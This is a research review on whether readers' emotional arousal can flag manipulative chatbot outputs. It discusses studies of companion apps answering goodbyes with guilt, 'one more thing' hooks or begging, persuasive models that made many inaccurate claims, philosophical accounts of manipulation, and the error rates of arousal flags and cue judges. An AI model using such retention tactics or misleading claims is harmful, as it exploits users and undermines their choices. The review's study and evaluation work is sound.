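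This is a much clearer benefit than in the headset experiment described earlier, where telling people about the sensors did not clearly protect their opinions. But the labels revealed the chatbot's hidden goal as well as its tactics, and people who learn that an adviser is working against them have good reason to ignore the advice, however calmly the adviser gives it. Both groups also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the chatbot's influence came from emotional tactics rather than ordinary arguments.

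In an earlier round of 12 interviews, one participant had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but could not tell how until the labels appeared. Supporters of an arousal marker hope to measure this kind of reaction. However, people can feel vaguely pressured without any emotional arousal, and Smith and colleagues report no measure of arousal.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companies that make companion apps have a different reason to manipulate people. They earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising when users keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation.

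The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell, and the proportion rose above half among some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read each reply and agreed almost perfectly about which ones were manipulative.

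| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match the individual apps' counts. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming that leaving would hurt the companion, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the companion physically holding the user back.

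Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), takes the app's lack of manipulative tactics as a sign that manipulation is a design choice and not an unavoidable feature of AI companionship. The result shows that an AI companion can let users leave without manipulating them, but not that other companies chose the tactics deliberately. De Freitas and colleagues note that the behaviour could come from developers' instructions or emerge from training, and that designers may not know how common it is.

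The audit measures how often companions use these tactics under artificial conditions. Real users might not say goodbye the way GPT-4o did, and a companion might respond differently to someone it has talked to for months than to a stranger. But the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship.

### Staying after goodbye

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults after exclusions (the working paper's abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers then had them say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did, on average.

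| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

Every manipulative reply significantly increased all three measures. The often-quoted "14×" comes from the "one more thing" reply, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. That increase of 3.37 is 14.7 times the original average, so people sent almost 16 times as many messages in all. The multiple is large because the starting average was close to zero. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added three or four short messages and less than a minute and a half.

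The control reply closes the conversation, while most of the others invite a response. For example, a user who is told there is one more thing has to write back to hear it. Some of the extra messages may therefore come from ordinary turn-taking rather than manipulation. A fairer control would have included a harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the chat. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who really need to leave might be harder to delay.

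A second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people, replicated the "one more thing" result. The reply worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it seems to need little rapport.

### Anger, curiosity and politeness

After the conversation, participants in the first experiment rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement.

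Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and wrote more messages and words after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a few quick retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. In the second experiment, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57, so people stayed without expecting to enjoy it more.

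These analyses have the same weakness as those in the sharing studies, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. Participants also rated their feelings only after chatting, so someone who had just spent two minutes questioning Jessie might have inferred that they had been curious.

The ratings don't measure how aroused people were either. Anger usually involves high arousal, but people were asked whether they felt angry, aggravated or mad, not whether they felt activated. Curiosity can be excited or mild. The anger result fits the idea behind the early research on sharing, that arousal pushes people to act, but the most effective reply worked mainly through curiosity.

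Participants' replies suggest a further explanation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied at least once after a manipulative message. About 43% answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, with some overlap between these groups. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One told the begging Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another offered to come back after eight that evening, even though Jessie had just grabbed their arm.

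People can therefore prolong a conversation out of politeness, without feeling much emotion. Politeness may also explain why guilt did not show up in the ratings, since people can soften a goodbye out of habit without feeling that they have wronged anyone.

### What the tactics cost companies

The third experiment tested whether the same replies could damage a company. In it, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and gave ratings from 0 to 100. The control this time was a neutral "Okay. That's all for now".

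| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 74 | 67 | 37 |
| Begs the user to stay | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Demands an answer | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 43 | 36 | 17 |

Grabbing and begging made people significantly more inclined to leave, complain and sue. Demanding an answer made them more inclined to leave and complain, but not to sue. The last two replies had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although protesting that the user was leaving made people hold the company somewhat more liable for harm.

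The "one more thing" reply was thus the most effective at keeping people engaged and among the least harmful to the company. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the control but did not seem to mind much. A company that dropped only the tactics that annoyed its users would keep this one.

These results are participants' stated intentions after reading one exchange about an imaginary app, and the study did not measure lost customers or revenue. Some evidence of a backlash did emerge unprompted when a participant in the first experiment posted Jessie's reply on Reddit. Other users called their own versions "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared Jessie to a former partner who had threatened suicide.

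### Longer relationships with companions

Fifteen minutes with Jessie can't show what happens in a relationship that lasts for months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

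Guilt might matter more here than it did in the experiment, because these users had someone or something to feel guilty about leaving. But Chen and Hiniker recruited people partly through online posts about their experiences, and people with dramatic stories may be more likely to post. Their interviews show that such behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but not how common it is or whether it made people stay.

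A longer conversation does not necessarily lead to a lasting habit either. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial did not test manipulative farewells, but it is a reason not to treat a few extra messages as a sign of addiction.

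### Why delaying people was easier than persuading them

The results of the two main studies are easier to compare in standard deviations. Jessie's manipulative replies increased the number of messages by 0.43 to 1.31 standard deviations. Explicit steering flipped more policy opinions than non-explicit steering, a difference equivalent to about 0.08 standard deviations.

The comparison favors the companion tactics because De Freitas and colleagues tested them against a reply that didn't try to keep the user from leaving, while Akbulut and colleagues compared a persuasive model that used many cues with one that used few. Measured against the cards, the model's effect on flipped policy opinions was about 0.41 standard deviations with explicit steering and 0.33 without. Even on this more generous comparison, the cues added little to the effect of the model's arguments.

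The outcomes also differ in how much they require of people. Sending one more message takes a few seconds, and politeness or curiosity is enough to prompt it. Changing sides on facial recognition means giving up a view that a person may hold for several reasons, which a frightening sentence doesn't address. A delay might still lead to persuasion if a chatbot used the extra time to argue for something, but Jessie had no position to argue for in any of these experiments.

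## Can an output arouse without manipulating, or manipulate without arousing?

An output can do either. An accurate warning about a stroke should alarm the reader, while a calm reply can mislead someone with an invented statistic without arousing them at all. Philosophers who study emotional manipulation mostly ask whether an emotion suits the situation, which measuring arousal can't establish. In recent experiments on political persuasion, the most persuasive chatbots relied on many factual claims, almost a third of which were inaccurate.

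### Emotions that fit the facts

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that one side of their father's face has started to droop and his speech is slurred. The chatbot replies that these are signs of a stroke and that the user should call an ambulance now. The user's arousal will probably rise sharply, but the danger is real, and fear helps them focus on making the call.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, explains why a reply like this is not manipulative. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person further from these ideals, so an emotional appeal meant to move the person closer is not manipulative. Noggle's example is a vivid description of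 starving children that makes a listener sad enough to give their suffering the weight it deserves.

An emotion can fall short of its ideal because it rests on a false belief. Othello's jealousy, for example, is inappropriate because Desdemona has not been unfaithful. An emotion can also fall short by making something seem more important than it is. Noggle borrows from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the idea that emotions direct people's attention. Fear can make someone notice an approaching tornado, which narrows their thinking but keeps it on the right thing.

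Anger and awe can fit the facts too. Warehouse workers who read an accurate report that their employer has underpaid them for years have good reason to be angry, and their anger may prompt them to check their payslips. Someone who learns that the light in a telescope image left its galaxy before the Earth existed may feel awe without having been manipulated.

### The same rise in arousal with different verdicts

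A true statement can be manipulative if it arouses an emotion that has nothing to do with the decision. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs so she will be too anxious to resist his choice. If they were deciding whether to take on a bigger mortgage, the same reminder could be sensible advice, and it might raise Jill's heart rate just as much.

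Noggle also asks how anyone could tell whether Smith manipulates Jones by making Jones angry. They would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects to change that. As a simplification, suppose that anger runs from 0 to 10. Smith acts manipulatively if:

|anger Smith aims for − anger Smith thinks is fitting| > |Jones's present anger − anger Smith thinks is fitting|

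The numbers below are invented.

| What Jones's landlord did | Fitting anger | Present anger | Anger Smith aims for | Change | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegally kept the deposit | 6 | 2 | 6 | +4 | No |
| Returned the deposit a day late | 2 | 2 | 6 | +4 | Yes |
| Illegally kept the deposit | 6 | 6 | 2 | −4 | Yes |

Jones's anger rises by four points in each of the first two rows, so an evaluator who measured only the change could not tell the two cases apart. In the last row, Smith manipulates Jones by calming him down. A chatbot could do the same by telling a user that their chest pain is only indigestion, to keep them chatting. An arousal flag would miss this reply, and the fall in arousal might make it look especially safe.

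Noggle defines fitting anger by what the influencer believes, so a sincere mistake about how angry someone should be is not manipulation, just as a sincere falsehood is not a lie. This is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view of how angry a user should be. Other philosophers use an objective standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That would suit an evaluator better, because they could check what the landlord did without guessing what the model believed.

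### What intensity can show about fit

Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that an emotion fits only if its strength is in proportion to its object. Someone who strongly admires a person who is only slightly admirable is overreacting, and someone who feels only slightly ashamed of a very shameful act is underreacting.

But measuring intensity gives only one side of that comparison. If a reader rates their arousal at 7 out of 9, an evaluator still has to decide whether the situation deserves a 7 or a 2, and can't determine that from the reader's bodily response. The rating is most informative when the subject is obviously trivial. If a message about a discount on trainers leaves readers close to panic, something is probably wrong with the message. Messages about medicine, money and politics are harder to judge because strong emotions about these subjects are often justified.

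Bodily arousal may also be the wrong kind of intensity to measure. Mason describes Tony, who correctly judges a danger to be mild but can't attend to anything else and is desperate to get away. His fear is out of proportion because of how strongly it affects his attention and motivation. Mason leaves open whether the feeling of bodily changes, such as a pounding heart, affects an emotion's fit at all.

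Arousal also doesn't show which emotion a person feels or whether it is appropriate. In Noggle's example, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret is appropriate. Peter's arousal might well rise, but it would rise in the same way if Mary had cancelled out of spite and his anger were justified.

### Barnhill's and Klenk's alternatives

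Anne Barnhill largely agrees with Noggle but adds a condition about self-interest. Under her definition, quoted in the Stanford entry, manipulation makes someone fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically, or in the present context likely, not in their self-interest. If a chatbot knowingly exaggerates the risks of smoking and frightens someone into quitting, Noggle would call this manipulation because the chatbot tried to cause more fear than the facts justify. For Barnhill it might not be, because quitting is good for the smoker. An evaluator using her definition would therefore have to judge the reader's interests as well as the facts.

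Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation has to aim at an unfitting state. In one counterexample, a politician makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents. Their anger is fitting, but it puts off undecided voters and helps him. In another, a politician who cares nothing about the environment wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers both politicians manipulative.

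Klenk explains this by arguing that manipulators are negligent. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. One test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons. The second politician would presumably have used bad arguments if those had won more votes.

If Klenk is right, identical messages can differ in whether they are manipulative, depending on how someone chose them, so neither the text nor the reader's reaction would be enough to identify manipulation. But many people will doubt that voters who accept a good argument have been manipulated, whatever a politician's motives.

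### Persuasion through many factual claims

The best evidence suggests that information is what makes chatbots persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

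The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Among participants who talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction told it to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the person's own views, both worked worse than the basic instruction.

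Instructions that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to produce more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. But there were only eight instructions, and the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so other differences between replies could account for some of the effect. For example, a model told to present evidence may write longer replies or sound more authoritative.

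The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training were also less accurate:

| | Average combination | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

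The last two rows show the number of claims multiplied by the share rated accurate or inaccurate. Accurate claims roughly tripled, while inaccurate ones increased about sevenfold. If each claim really added 0.30 points, the 16.5 extra claims would add about 5 points, which is most of the 6.5-point difference in persuasion.

The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information also did not make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The results are still consistent with readers treating true and false claims alike. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes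 chatbots as equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie.

None of the eight instructions in these experiments told a model to frighten, anger or shame anyone, so the results don't show that facts persuade better than fear. The Google DeepMind experiments come closer to testing that, and they found that adding manipulative cues made little difference to political opinions.

### Voters and paid persuaders

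Experiments during election campaigns support this. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the top two candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

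Facts and evidence, including arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some of the evidence was inaccurate, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia also notes, so the attempt to influence them was not hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. But a person who knows that a chatbot is trying to change their vote may still not know that the unemployment figure it gives is wrong.

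*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also outperform human persuaders who are paid an incentive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) records that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the task was to influence people's answers in a quiz. A quiz is useful here because its answers are right or wrong, and people are unlikely to have strong feelings about most of them.

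Much of the models' advantage may come from the amount of information they give. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found results consistent with this in a regression that predicted people's final opinions from the number of fact-checkable claims in the conversation and whether the persuader was an AI. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. But as in the mediation analyses of arousal and sharing, the persuaders chose how many claims to make, so the number may partly reflect something else, such as how well they knew the subject.

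Models do not always have this advantage. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). But four of those studies tested single messages, mostly from the much older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than single messages, so those studies probably understate how persuasive current chatbots can be.

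### Calm ways to manipulate

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* summarises the British and three-country studies as showing that chatbots persuade less by psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims. Persuading someone with true and relevant facts is not manipulation on Noggle's account, but this contrast is too simple because a series of factual claims can manipulate in several ways.

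An output can manipulate without arousing emotion, most obviously by misstating facts. Noggle counts lies as manipulative but not honest errors, so it is unclear how to classify a model that invents a figure without intending to deceive. The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to outputs rather than intentions.

Klenk's account applies most clearly to a training method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. On open models that the researchers had trained only for ordinary conversation, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Klenk would probably call this method negligent even when every claim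 in the chosen reply was true, because it selected replies for their predicted effect on opinions, whether or not they gave the person good reasons.

Selective evidence can mislead without any false statements. Noggle describes charities that collect money for a good cause but don't mention that most of it pays for overheads, including large salaries. A manipulator can also draw attention to true but irrelevant facts, or supply so many that the person can't concentrate on the relevant ones.

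This last tactic raises a doubt about the benefits of information-heavy persuasion. If a conversation with 22 claims lasted the average nine minutes, the reader would get a new claim about every 25 seconds and have little time to check any of them. Some people may have changed their minds because they weighed the evidence, and others because there seemed to be so much of it. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the number of claims the same and varying their relevance, much as earlier persuasion studies varied the strength of arguments.

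The Stanford entry cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear, equally accurately, that 10% die. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient. If so, the surgeon is probably manipulating the patient with the more soothing wording.

Flattery is another calm tactic. The Stanford entry's list of ways Irving might manipulate Tonya begins with charming her into wanting to please him. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's weak business plan and then recommends a loan. On Noggle's account, this is manipulative if the praise is insincere, because it encourages a false belief about the plan. Accurate praise for a good plan would not be manipulative. Either kind of praise might leave the user mildly pleased, with no noticeable change in heart rate.

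### Did these studies measure arousal?

None of these results on factual persuasion includes a measure of participants' arousal. The idea that information-heavy conversations leave people calm is inferred from the style of the messages and may often be wrong. A plain list of figures on hospital deaths could frighten a patient waiting for surgery, and a well-sourced argument against a political party could infuriate its supporters.

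In a small virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, a chatbot became more persuasive without a clear change in participants' self-reported arousal. This is more direct evidence that persuasion can increase without arousal increasing. A stronger test would record skin conductance while people talked to models that made either many claims or few, then check whether the most persuasive conversations were also the most arousing.

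### The four combinations

The examples in this table assume a typical reader.

| | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **High arousal** | A chatbot accurately warns that a user's father has signs of a stroke. | A chatbot falsely warns that thieves will empty a user's bank account tonight unless they move their money. |
| **Low arousal** | A chatbot compares two mortgages accurately, including all the fees. | A chatbot calmly recommends a pension fund and deliberately leaves out its high fees. |

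A good measure of evoked arousal could distinguish outputs that arouse from those that don't. To tell whether an output is manipulative, an evaluator would have to check whether its claims are true and relevant to the decision, and what the chatbot left out. On Klenk's account, they would also need to know how the system chose its reply.

The same words can be manipulative in one case and not in another. Suppose a private clinic's chatbot sends a stroke warning to everyone who reports a headache, because frightened people buy more brain scans. Those readers might be just as alarmed as someone who gets the same warning when their father really is having a stroke.

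## How well would an arousal flag work in an evaluation?

An arousal flag is a rule that marks an output for review when its arousal score passes a threshold. There seems to be no published test of how accurately such a flag would identify manipulative outputs. Because manipulation is rare in ordinary conversations, most of the replies that even a fairly accurate flag marked there would be honest. The flag would be right more often with a model that had been told to manipulate, but evaluators can already search that model's replies for manipulative tactics. Arousal is more useful as a measurement in experiments with readers than as a test that a model has to pass.

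### Error rates and base rates

Sensitivity is the share of manipulative outputs that a flag catches, and specificity is the share of all other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. A reviewer who opens a flagged reply wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged outputs that really are manipulative. The PPV also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are manipulative:

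PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Assume that an arousal flag has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. For the base rate, take the Gemini experiments, in which Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 8.8% of replies when the model had a hidden goal and in 30.3% when they also told it to use the cues. Counting every reply with a cue as manipulative is a simplification. At the lower rate, 1,000 replies would give these results:

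1. There are 88 manipulative replies, and the flag catches 70% of them, or about 62.
2. There are 912 other replies, and the flag wrongly marks 20% of them, or about 182.
3. The flag marks 244 replies in all, and 62 of them are manipulative, so the PPV is about 25%.

The table repeats the calculation for 30.3% and for 1.9%, the rate when the model was simply helping simulated users to decide.

| Per 1,000 replies | Simply helping (1.9%) | Hidden goal (8.8%) | Told to use cues (30.3%) |
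|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies caught | 13 | 62 | 212 |
| Manipulative replies missed | 6 | 26 | 91 |
| Other replies wrongly flagged | 196 | 182 | 139 |
| PPV | 6% | 25% | 60% |

For screening ordinary traffic, even the 25% is too high, because most chatbots don't have a hidden goal. The 1.9% is closer, but it may also be too high. Simulated users drew more cues from the model than real people did under both kinds of steering, and the judge may have identified some cues by mistake. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct. Reviewers who see that many false alarms are likely to stop taking the flags seriously. For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1.9%, the specificity would have to be 98.6%.

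The flag does better with a model told to manipulate, since about 60% of the flagged replies are manipulative. But about 14% of the unflagged replies are manipulative too, so an evaluator couldn't treat them as safe.

The assumed error rates are also hard to achieve. Suppose the arousal scores of manipulative and other replies follow two bell curves of equal width. To reach 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, manipulative replies would have to score about 1.4 standard deviations higher on average, a very large difference. If the difference were 0.3 standard deviations, a flag with 80% specificity would catch only 29% of manipulative replies. Its PPV at the 8.8% base rate would be 12%, little better than choosing replies at random.

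### How well do detectors of manipulative language work?

Evaluators can instead have a language model search transcripts for manipulative tactics. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest this works well on obvious cases and poorly on subtle ones.

*From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 238 Polish dialogues. Annotators had marked the passages that used any of 11 emotional techniques, such as inducing fear, guilt or shame, and three psychologists had corrected the annotations. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 score of 0.513 out of 1. It found about half of the techniques, and about 63% of those it reported were correct. GPT-4o found only 15%. When the models also had to locate the exact passage, the best F1 score fell to 0.276.

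Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers kept only dialogues in which at least one model had correctly identified a technique. Every dialogue also contained at least one technique, so the study can't show how often the models would wrongly flag a harmless conversation, which is the error that matters most when manipulation is rare.

Scores were higher in *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025), a benchmark covering seven kinds of harm, from economic to psychological. Models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 scored between 65.2% and 89.7%, but were consistently weak at recognising patterns that undermine a person's autonomy. This is a serious gap, because philosophers often treat loss of autonomy as what makes manipulation wrong. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. In the Polish study, the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were clearly better than the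 others at naming techniques, so current models probably do better still.

Google DeepMind's judge, described earlier, caught 93.8% of the cues in clear-cut examples. It also seems to raise few false alarms in ordinary conversations. It found cues in 1.9% of replies from the model that was simply helping, so it wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of them, compared with 20% for the assumed arousal flag. However, the judge was much less reliable on borderline replies, which people also disagreed about.

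That disagreement limits every detector of this kind. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation strategies, used an AI judge to evaluate 13 models in conversations with simulated users, and it acknowledges that assessing covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation. An arousal flag has the same problem, because someone has to decide which outputs are manipulative before anyone can choose a threshold or find out how often the flag is right. This is true even though arousal appeals partly because a sensor reading doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

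### What would arousal add to a cue judge?

Evaluators who already have a cue judge should collect arousal scores only if the scores improve its results. To test this, they could fit two models to the same set of replies:

- Cues only: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₈c₈
- Cues and arousal: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₈c₈ + γ × arousal

Here p is the probability that a reply is manipulative, and each c is 1 if the judge found that cue and 0 if it didn't. The coefficient γ describes how arousal changes the odds of manipulation among replies with the same cues. With thousands of replies, γ could be statistically significant and still too small to matter. A better test is to apply both models to new conversations, set them to catch the same share of manipulative replies, and count the false alarms the arousal score prevents.

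Experts would have to label the replies by checking for false claims, irrelevant claims and important omissions. The labels can't come from the cue judge, because if "manipulative" just means "contains a cue", the first model will predict the labels perfectly and adding arousal can't improve the predictions.

The flag's usefulness also depends on the kind of arousal score. A score predicted from the text uses the same words that the judge has already processed, so it may add little information. Readers' own reactions could provide information that isn't in the text, such as a private worry that the reply touched on, but they cost far more to collect.

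The benefit also depends on whether the judge and the flag make the same mistakes. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that the base rate is 8.8%. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 116, of which 70 are manipulative, and misses 18. An evaluator could add the assumed arousal flag in two ways:

- To find what the judge missed, the evaluator applies the flag to the 884 replies that the judge passed. If the two make independent mistakes, the flag catches 12 of the 18 but adds 173 false alarms.
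- To check what the judge found, the evaluator keeps only replies that both have flagged. This leaves 58 replies, of which 49 are manipulative, so the PPV rises from 61% to 84%. But the evaluator has now discarded 21 manipulative replies that the judge had caught.

A judge and an arousal flag would probably make many of the same mistakes. An honest warning about a stroke might lead the judge to report an appeal to fear, and might also alarm the reader enough to trigger the flag. Both could miss a made-up statistic that is stated calmly.

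No one seems to have directly tested adding arousal to a cue judge. The closest evidence concerns deception. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) compared deceptive and honest texts in five collections. The correlation between deception and the share of emotion words ranged from −0.08 to 0.08, so emotion words accounted for less than 1% of the variation in every collection. Words for anxiety and anger were no better at predicting deception. The study measured expressed emotion, not readers' arousal, and plenty of manipulation involves no lies, but the results give no reason to expect much from the emotional tone of a text.

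In a similar test, Shen and colleagues gave the models predicting belief change each person's demographics and personality scores as well as the transcript. With the extra information, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the actual change fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only one of the four models clearly improved. Information that seems relevant may therefore add little once a model has the whole conversation. Arousal might add more because it is a reaction to the conversation rather than a fixed trait, but that would need to be tested.

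### A study that could validate the marker

To replace the assumed error rates with measured ones, researchers would need a large sample of chatbot replies to people facing a decision. Experts would label each reply as manipulative or honest without seeing any arousal data. The researchers would then measure the arousal of several people as they read each reply, and of others as they read a neutral text for comparison. With 200 manipulative and 200 honest replies, they could estimate sensitivity and specificity to within about 6 percentage points.

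The test replies should come from normal use or realistic tests. If the researchers wrote the manipulative replies themselves and made half of them calm, they would largely be choosing the flag's sensitivity instead of measuring it.

A separate experiment would test what arousal does to readers:

1. The researchers write replies that recommend a choice, some with strong arguments and some with weak ones.
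2. They produce a calm and an arousing version of each reply, with the same facts and arguments.
3. They randomly assign each participant to one version and measure arousal before and after, to check that the arousing version worked.
4. They record the participant's belief before and after reading, then offer a choice with real consequences, such as whether to give up part of a bonus.
5. They repeat the experiment on several topics and in several countries, and analyse each one separately.

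Chen and Eger have shown that the second step is feasible. Three people rated how closely GPT-4o's rewrites matched the content of the originals for a sample of 50 arguments. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. In a validation study, researchers should check every pair and discard any in which the facts changed.

The measurements in the third step matter because, if both versions aroused readers equally, the experiment would have tested the wording but not arousal.

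The argument-strength test described earlier would need about 350 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations. That is 1,400 people for each topic in each country. Three topics in three countries would require about 12,500 people, somewhat more than the 10,101 in the Google DeepMind experiments.

In those experiments, results in India nearly always differed from those in the UK and the US, while nine of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. If a flag were developed in the US, testing it only in the UK would therefore not be very demanding. Topics matter too, because honest messages about cancer may arouse readers more than manipulative messages about broadband, in which case no single threshold would work for both.

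The marker would have strong support if three results held on topics and in countries that the researchers had not used to set the threshold:

- Manipulative replies aroused readers clearly more than honest replies about the same decision.
- One threshold gave similar error rates across topics and countries.
- Arousal reduced false alarms even after the evaluators had taken the cues into account.

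If argument strength also mattered less to readers of the arousing versions, that would help explain why the marker works, but the marker could work without this effect.

The marker would fail if honest replies about the same decision were just as arousing as manipulative ones. It would also fail as a general tool if the threshold had to change with every topic, because evaluators would need a new validation study for each use. If more arousing versions of a message changed more minds, but argument strength mattered as much as it did in the less arousing versions, arousal would be a sign that a message is influential, not that it has bypassed reasoning.

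### Training a model to keep its score low

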